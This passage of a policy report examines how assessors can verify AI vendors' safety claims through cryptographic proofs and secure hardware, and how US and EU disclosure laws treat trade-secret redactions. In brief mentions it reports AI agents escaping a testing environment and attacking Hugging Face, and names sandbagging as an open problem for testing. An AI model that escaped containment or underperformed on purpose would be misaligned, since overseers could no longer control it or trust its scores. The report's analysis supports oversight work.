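- FlashProve-Next works with the model as the vendor really serves it and proves only random samples of the calculation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, acknowledges that under the default settings a vendor could skip just under half of the work and still pass.

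Song's default is 105 samples from each of three pools. If half the work in a pool is bad, the probability that all 105 samples miss it is 0.5¹⁰⁵. This probability has to be so small because a cheating vendor could make an enormous number of private attempts and publish only the one that passed. Lowering the tolerated share of bad work from a half to a tenth takes 691 samples from each pool, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times the resources.

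An assessor also has to trust the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, to show that the FlashProve protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

### A hidden test on a hidden model

Secure hardware has already protected a vendor's real secrets in an assessment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one by AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and one by Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their unpublished prompts or the model's responses. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute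 used the same software only with public material, including the old model GPT-2. There is less evidence for the zero-knowledge systems, because their developers' published tests used open models.

The main gain for an assessor is that the vendor can't train its next model on the test questions. The pilot did not give the testers deeper access to the model, but in a future pilot the agreed program might examine the model's hidden layers and release only a verdict. This would provide some of the benefits of deeper access without exposing the weights.

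The price depends heavily on the chips. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small Llama model on secure Amazon machines without graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics chip, and took about 100 times as long. The secure mode only about doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from the lack of a graphics chip. The researchers expect that a system with secure graphics chips could cost as little as five times the normal price.

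The model had to be compressed to fit into memory. It scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent uncompressed, although a shorter input limit explains part of the gap. On a test of weapons knowledge, where a low score is a pass, a similar drop could turn a fail into a pass, and the signature on the score would still be valid. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that compression has little effect on the score for the test in question.

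The assessor also has to trust the chip's maker. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee for its H100 chips. This matters because the vendor may control the building that houses the chips. The Gemini tests ran on Google's own cloud, so Google operated the machines that were meant to hide the testers' questions from it. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with them, but assessors who distrust a vendor should want the machines somewhere neither side controls. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware. No single maker could then fake the result unnoticed, but a flaw in any of the chips could leak the secrets.

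### Proofs about training data

A vendor that has committed to its dataset can easily prove that a document is in it, but proving that the vendor trained on nothing else is much harder. The proof has to cover every step from the untrained model to the final weights, because an undisclosed document could enter at any step the proof leaves out.

Proving every training step cryptographically is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier called VGG-11, so 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The paper's own system instead proves how well the finished model does on a test that the assessor chooses after the vendor has committed to the weights. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Although the paper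 calls this a proof of training, the proof doesn't show which data the vendor used.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes much closer to a practical answer by checking only some of the model's updates. Its software keeps a signed record of every update, with fingerprints of the old weights, the data and the new weights. Each record must be consistent with the next. The software then replays a random selection of updates to check that the recorded data really turn the old weights into the new ones. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with this method.

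If the software replays a share p of the updates and the vendor has faked k of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1 percent, the chance is more than 99 percent for a vendor that fakes 500 updates, but only 1 percent for one that fakes a single update. In one experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to change a model's behaviour. That many could fit into a single update, though training on them only once might not have the same effect.

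When a developer opens its data and training process, outsiders can use Liu and Sharma's method to confirm which data it used and which it left out. If the developer releases only the weights, they can still confirm that it did not train on particular test questions. The method can't yet check a model that people can reach only through an API, which is how many leading vendors sell theirs. The practical version also assumes that a vendor can't tamper with recording software that runs on its own machines.

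A dishonest vendor might even produce a consistent record of a training run that never happened. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose preventing this with an independent witness, a device that the assessor attaches to the network to fingerprint the messages between the vendor's machines. In June 2026 they estimated that their design would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a working version was about three years away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, in which only some parts of the model process each token.

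Other methods answer narrower questions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the vendor fine-tunes a model on anything outside an approved list, but the proof can't show what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) looks for statistical signs that a model has not seen a dataset by comparing the model with one known not to have seen it. This provides evidence rather than proof, but it is better than searching for signs that the model has seen the dataset and concluding from their absence that it hasn't.

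### Choosing what to prove

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a vendor commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An assessor can then ask for the result of any calculation on them, with a proof that the vendor did it correctly. To check a vendor's filter, for example, the assessor could ask how many documents a particular classifier flags as dangerous. In the table, the test score of 12 out of 200 and the limit of 50 documents are invented.

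| Question in the study | A statement that could answer part of it | Progress so far | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the deployed model the one the assessor tested? | The committed weights produced this reply | Prototype tested on a 400-billion-parameter open model | Whether the tools and safeguards around it are the same |
| Does the model know too little to help make a weapon? | It answered 12 of these 200 questions correctly | Secure hardware has run confidential tests on a Google model | Whether the questions measure danger, and whether the model tried |
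| Did the vendor's filter work? | An agreed classifier flags at most 50 documents in the committed data | Research prototypes | Whether the classifier recognises dangerous text |
| Did the vendor train on this document? | The full training record does not contain this text | Tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters | Whether a paraphrase counts |
| Did training stay below a legal threshold? | The run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Design only | Whether compute is a good guide to risk |
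| Would staff shut the model down in time? | None | None | Everything |

Luck and colleagues show that a valid proof can be badly misleading. In their experiments, a model passed an audit that required 99 percent accuracy but got less than 30 percent right on new examples of the same kind. The proof was valid, but the vendor knew the audit questions in advance and built the model to pass. They examined nine published methods and found six at least partly vulnerable to this. The remedy is to have the vendor commit to a model before assessors test it on new questions. Assessors have to keep writing questions because each set is safe to use only once.

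Tests with fresh questions can still measure the wrong thing. Most of the situational awareness tests in DeepMind's safety case repeated one problem, and proving that the scores were correct would not have made the tests more varied. A proof of a low score also can't show that the model performed as well as it could, so sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) remains an unresolved objection.

Safeguards outside the model cause a similar problem. A vendor might pass a safety test because a separate program blocks dangerous answers, then switch that program off after release, and a proof about the weights would still succeed. FlashProve-Next also commits the vendor to its hidden instructions for the model, but Song leaves external classifiers out of the current version. An assessor who relied on such a safeguard would need a separate check that it was still running.

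Before anyone can prove whether a text was in a model's training data, there has to be an agreed definition of what counts as being in it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership of a training set an "inherently fuzzy concept". A record can show that a particular weapons manual was absent, but the model may still have learned the same procedure from a translation or a forum post. Someone with the relevant expertise has to decide which texts to look for and how close a match has to be.

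Proving that a vendor has disclosed its failed experiments is harder still. A vendor could prove that one safeguard passed its test without disclosing that others failed. To rule this out, an assessor would need a complete record of the vendor's experiments, just as they would need a complete record of training to rule out undisclosed data. An assessor embedded at the vendor might learn about the failures sooner by asking an engineer.

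## What the law requires and what it lets vendors withhold

So far, vendors have mostly chosen whether to host an embedded assessor or run a cryptographic proof, but legislators have made some other disclosures compulsory. California's law on frontier AI is in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has rules for general-purpose models. None of these requires vendors to publish their trade secrets, so the effect of these rules depends largely on what a government can see in private and whether anyone can challenge a vendor that withholds too much.

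### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. When it releases a new model, it also has to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outsiders were involved. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, covering only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through a weapon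 that a model helped someone build.

A vendor can meet these duties while revealing very little about how it made its model. It has to describe its approach to safeguards, but it could write only that it filters weapons material out of its training data. It wouldn't need to redact anything, because the law doesn't require it to disclose the filter, the architecture or the failed experiments.

The state learns somewhat more than the public. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report critical safety incidents. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, so a vendor can be fairly candid in them without informing its competitors.

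Few incidents trigger the reporting duty in SB 53. When OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had no duty to report it under the law, according to Goyal and colleagues. A company must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is hurt. OpenAI let in outside investigators afterwards, but they could look into only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

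#### Redactions under SB 53

A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Suppose a vendor's draft risk summary said that its filter missed 4 percent of dangerous pages. In the published version, the vendor could replace the figure with a note that it had removed a performance measurement to protect a trade secret. Readers would at least know that a number was missing. But the vendor would have written the note itself, and readers would have no outsider's account of whether the conclusion depended on the number, of the kind METR provides in its redaction summaries.

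SB 53 gives no official the right to demand an unredacted version and sets out no procedure for contesting a redaction. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and could presumably argue that a redaction wasn't necessary, but would have to decide whether to sue without seeing the redacted text. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A vendor might break that rule if it redacted the 4 percent but kept a sentence about how thorough its filter was. This rule is the closest the law comes to limiting misleading redactions, but someone has to suspect a problem before they can apply it.

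An employee might raise the suspicion. A developer can't use a contract, including a non-disclosure agreement, to stop staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It also can't punish them for doing so. The protection seems to leave out embedded assessors, since they work for someone else, and it doesn't cover an employee who takes the concern to an assessor instead of the government.

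### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's, with the same thresholds and almost word-for-word the same grounds for redaction.

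New York requires developers to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle the ten subjects, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, to publish more, or to share information after an incident. A later rule could give the office the unredacted documents, although the act doesn't guarantee this.

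According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier version of the act would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It would also have required a yearly independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act has no third-party audit and no protection for whistleblowers.

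California dropped its audit requirement in much the same way. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so a developer that uses none could presumably comply by saying so.

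### The European Union's files

The EU relies more on private files than on public documents. The public gets a summary of the training content. Signatories of the code of practice also keep a fuller file on each model, which they give to the authorities on request and in confidence. That file has no public version, so nothing is redacted, and outsiders can't see what a fuller answer would have contained. But an EU official who thinks a filter is described in too little detail can ask for more, which California officials have no stated right to do.

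The strictest European rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues list criteria that the European Commission can use to identify these models besides the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, such as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the model's reach. The Commission presumes that a model's reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

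Vendors keep most of these facts private, except for market reach, so a regulator may have to take a vendor's word on whether the rules apply to that vendor. California's legislators saw this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider whether anyone besides the developer could verify that the definitions are met.

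### Hattingh's objection and remedies

Hattingh criticised the bills then under discussion in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. All four let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect a trade secret, and none had a process for testing the claim. He expected some developers to label information a trade secret when it wasn't one, but he had a more serious complaint about redactions made in good faith.

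He imagines a developer that invents a new and very efficient safety test, which competitors could copy as soon as they knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure. Readers would know that the model had passed a test but could not judge whether the test was any good. An auditor who checked the redaction against the bill would have to approve it, because the procedure is a trade secret.

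Hattingh therefore wanted a public-interest exception. Under his draft, a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that people need in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still withhold it for another reason, such as national security. He also wanted developers to submit their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redactions or suggest another way to disclose the substance, and would then publish a revised document.

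Neither California nor New York adopted either idea. New York moved further from both when it dropped the state's guaranteed access to unredacted documents.

The exception would be harder to use than it looks. METR's analysis of what might slow down Anthropic's research is the kind of evidence Hattingh has in mind, because it bears directly on how fast the danger could grow. If his exception had applied, Anthropic could still have redacted the analysis, citing public safety instead of trade secrecy, since it believes the details could help other developers go faster. Someone would then have had to examine the safety claim, so the procedure for contesting redactions may matter more than Hattingh allows. He considers the exception more important, partly because it would show companies what to expect from future laws.

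Developers might reply that "reasonably informed" is too vague to comply with. Hattingh answers that nobody can list in advance which facts will matter for safety, and that legislators can add specific rules where they do know, for instance that model weights always stay secret. The exception would also leave developers free to decide what to put in a framework and how to word it.

### What chemical and fracking companies have to show

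Other industries already face challenges to their trade secret claims. Hattingh explains that under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, a company that claims a trade secret may have to show why the information qualifies. The public can petition the government to challenge the claim. Several states have similar procedures for the fluids that fracking companies pump underground to release oil and gas.

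The AI laws accept a vendor's claim of secrecy without justification until somebody sues, whereas chemicals law requires the vendor to be ready to justify the claim. That requirement discourages vendors from claiming secrecy for information no competitor would want. It is a small burden on an honest company, since a company that has taken reasonable measures to protect a secret should already know why the secret is valuable.

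Some states limit trade secrecy by subject. California's Public Resources Code exempts certain health and safety data from trade secret protection. Pennsylvania's storage tank rules can require a company to disclose trade secrets that bear on public health or the environment. An AI law could likewise list kinds of evidence that a vendor may never redact as a trade secret, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A vendor would then have to make public the share of dangerous pages its filter misses, but could keep the filter's cut-off score private.

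The comparison has limits because an official who reads an unredacted list of chemicals can look up what each one does to people. With an unredacted description of a new safety test, the official has to judge whether outsiders need that description to understand the risk, and two experts might well disagree. To make that judgment, a state attorney general's office would probably have to hire people who could otherwise work for METR or Anthropic.

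### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a federal version. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September, with new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

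The bill was not yet law in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan as one of three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The July text comes closer to Hattingh's proposals than either state law does.

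| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not law |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Government receives unredacted versions | No | Only if the new office makes a rule | Yes |
| Officials can contest a redaction | Only by suing | Only by suing | Yes, in some reports |
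| Public-interest exception for trade secrets | No | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a breach of the disclosure rules | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later breach | $1 million for each day |

The bill also drops the requirement that someone be hurt before a loss of control counts as a critical incident. If OpenAI's agents were out of its control when they attacked Hugging Face, the company would have had three days to report the incident under the bill.

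#### Audits in the bill

The kind of audit depends on the company's size. A large developer (more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows its own safety framework. For a very large developer (more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending), a government-licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and would report at least every six months.

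A vendor with a weak framework can follow it perfectly, so checking only for compliance can reward a company for promising little. An assessor who also judges adequacy can object to the framework itself. METR did this when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the published evidence inadequate.

Both kinds of assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A developer could protect its secrets by making the yearly auditor read documents on its premises and by restricting note-taking. Its restrictions on the licensed organisation would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the assessment report would have to describe any material limit on access. Transluce negotiated a similar arrangement that let it say publicly what OpenAI had refused it.

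Vendors would publish redacted versions of these reports. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 30 days to review any redaction in a licensed organisation's report that the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought was too broad, and could read the full report in private. Nobody outside government could ask for a review, although they can for chemicals. The bill does not provide this review for the frameworks and risk summaries that developers write themselves, but the Under Secretary could make rules for those redactions as well.

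The July text is also unclear about the yearly audit. It generally requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, but the passage on these audits entitles the Under Secretary only to a redacted report. The text also lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that neither state's law includes. These mechanisms include training data filters and most of the other safeguards in a safety case. A vendor could therefore hide a method that all its competitors know, which it couldn't do by claiming a trade secret. Some secrecy about safeguards makes sense, because an attacker can use a description of a monitor to avoid it, but legislators could have covered that case with the existing grounds of cybersecurity and public safety.

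Industry objects to the audits themselves. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice warned that an earlier draft's auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". The July text partly addresses this concern by exempting the licensed organisations' reports from freedom of information requests and letting developers impose confidentiality. It can't guarantee that an assessor's computers are secure, and METR's stolen key shows that this is a reasonable worry.

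Some developers may face audits before Congress votes. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Whether forced publication is a taking

A legislature that went as far as Hattingh wants would probably face a constitutional challenge. Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the same rule binds the states. A vendor could argue as follows:

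1. A trade secret is property.
2. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value.
3. The vendor invested in the secret with a reasonable expectation that it would stay secret.
4. A law that forces publication therefore takes the vendor's property, and the government has to pay for it.

American courts accept that trade secrets are property, but a vendor has to show that it has one. A vendor that makes only general claims, as xAI did in its challenge to California's training data law, may lose on this point before the court considers any expectation of secrecy.

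The claim about lost value is strong when a law requires publication. It is much weaker when a vendor has to show the information only to a regulator or an assessor who must keep it confidential, because competitors still don't have it. A law that gave assessors confidential access to a filtering recipe would therefore run a smaller constitutional risk than one that required its publication. Assessors can test most steps in a safety case without the public seeing the evidence.

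#### Monsanto and Philip Morris

Most of the argument in court has been about whether companies could reasonably expect secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides after the agency assured it of secrecy. A later law allowed the agency to publish such data to protect people or the environment from unreasonable risk. As Hattingh explains, the Supreme Court held that publishing the earlier data would be a taking, because the assurances had given Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy. But the agency could publish data that Monsanto submitted after the law changed, when there was no such promise. For the earlier data, Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation, which would not necessarily have kept the data secret.

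*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more favourable to companies. Massachusetts wanted to publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. Although the state had never promised the manufacturers secrecy, a federal appeals court found that they had a reasonable expectation of it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

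AI vendors can't point to a tradition that old, but legislators may be starting one. Hattingh fears that if early AI laws let developers redact every trade secret, a court will later find that they invested with the expectation of keeping those secrets. He finds this ironic because a report that motivated one of the bills cites the tobacco industry's secrecy as a mistake to avoid.

The severity of the danger depends on which case a court follows. Under *Monsanto*, a legislature can change expectations by announcing a new rule, at least for information that companies create or submit afterwards. So California could amend SB 53 next year and apply the amendment only to later models. Under the reasoning in *Philip Morris*, a few more years of unconditional exemptions could make that harder. An AI vendor would have a particularly good claim if a state tried to publish information the vendor had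 already submitted under the present promise of confidentiality.

#### Disclosure in return for a benefit

A government can also offer companies something in exchange for disclosure instead of requiring it. If a company chooses to publish its safety evidence to obtain a registration or protection from lawsuits, it is hard to describe the result as a seizure. Hattingh cites a proposed federal law that would protect AI developers from some liability if they made a public disclosure. They could redact trade secrets only if these were unrelated to the product's safety.

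The vendor has to be offered a real benefit in return for disclosure. Hattingh adds that permission to take part in a market might "arguably" count as one. The doubt is justified, because the tobacco companies in *Philip Morris* won even though they wanted to go on selling in Massachusetts. A vendor told to publish its methods or leave a state with tens of millions of customers could argue that it had no choice. Protection from lawsuits is a safer offer legally, because a vendor can refuse it and keep operating. However, the vendors with the most to hide may be the ones that refuse.

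New York already has a registration system that could be used to collect safety evidence. From January, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. For now, the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. No court has had to decide whether a state could add safety evidence to such a form.

Vendors could raise other objections, for example that a disclosure law compels them to speak. Hattingh thinks these are easier to answer if the law requires disclosure only of facts reasonably related to safety and gives companies notice and a hearing.

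### Secrecy claims in court

People harmed by an AI system can try to obtain evidence by suing. US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which can be stricter than what was usual. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. The owner was at fault even though few tugs carried radios, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. An AI vendor therefore can't excuse poor safety testing just by showing that its competitors test no better. But the person suing has to find out how the vendor tested, and the vendor holds the records.

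Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied how companies and governments resist requests for disclosure. They describe a "Catch-22" in which a court won't order disclosure until the person asking can show why they need the information, which they often can't do without already having it.

The best-documented disputes concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. Prosecutors use its results, and defendants have asked to inspect its source code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused one such request, reasoning that the defence expert already understood the method from patents and published articles, and that existing studies had tested the program's reliability. Much of that evidence came from TrueAllele's developer,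 who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as evidence that the program worked. The defence could also point to FST, another program based on the same kind of method. Outsiders who inspected FST's code found an undocumented step that left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. Later work showed that this step made defendants look more likely to be guilty.

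The FST example gives good reason to doubt that a description of a method is enough. A description usually fits many different programs, and some of them may contain a serious mistake. Similarly, if a vendor explains how its filter scores web pages but withholds the cut-off, the filter could be strict or almost useless. The defence also needed a lot of luck, since outsiders could inspect FST's code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

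*Pickett* is the exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. A vendor facing a similar request has reason to expect to win. But most of these disputes were about whether an expert's evidence was admissible, and a court might be more willing to order disclosure in a lawsuit about the vendor's own conduct.

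A judge may also acknowledge that information is missing and rely on a tool anyway. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court reviewed the sentence of a man whose judge had used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending. The man couldn't see how COMPAS calculated his score, but the court ruled that the process was fair because he had been able to challenge the score and the information that went into it. It ordered that future reports containing a COMPAS score carry a written warning that the method is proprietary and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads the warning knows of the doubt but can't investigate it.

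Judges can choose something between full disclosure and none. For example, they can let one side's expert read the code under an order not to pass it on, much as a vendor does with an assessor. Cen and colleagues propose that courts first establish what the person suing has to prove, then consider whether another kind of access would do as well. Someone who can't see inside a model might be able to prove their claim with user logs and enough computing power to query the model many times. Cen and colleagues also report that cases have often settled after court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws. A settlement may compensate the person who sued, but it can also keep the flaw out of a public judgment.

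Getting the vendor's evidence is even harder when the vendor isn't a party to the case. If a hospital or a government department bought the system, the person harmed may sue the buyer, and courts protect outsiders from demands for records more than they protect the parties. The buyer may never have seen the evidence. By the time a court decides, the vendor may also have updated or withdrawn the model. SB 53 requires developers to keep, for five years, the text they redact from their published documents, but it doesn't require them to keep the model.
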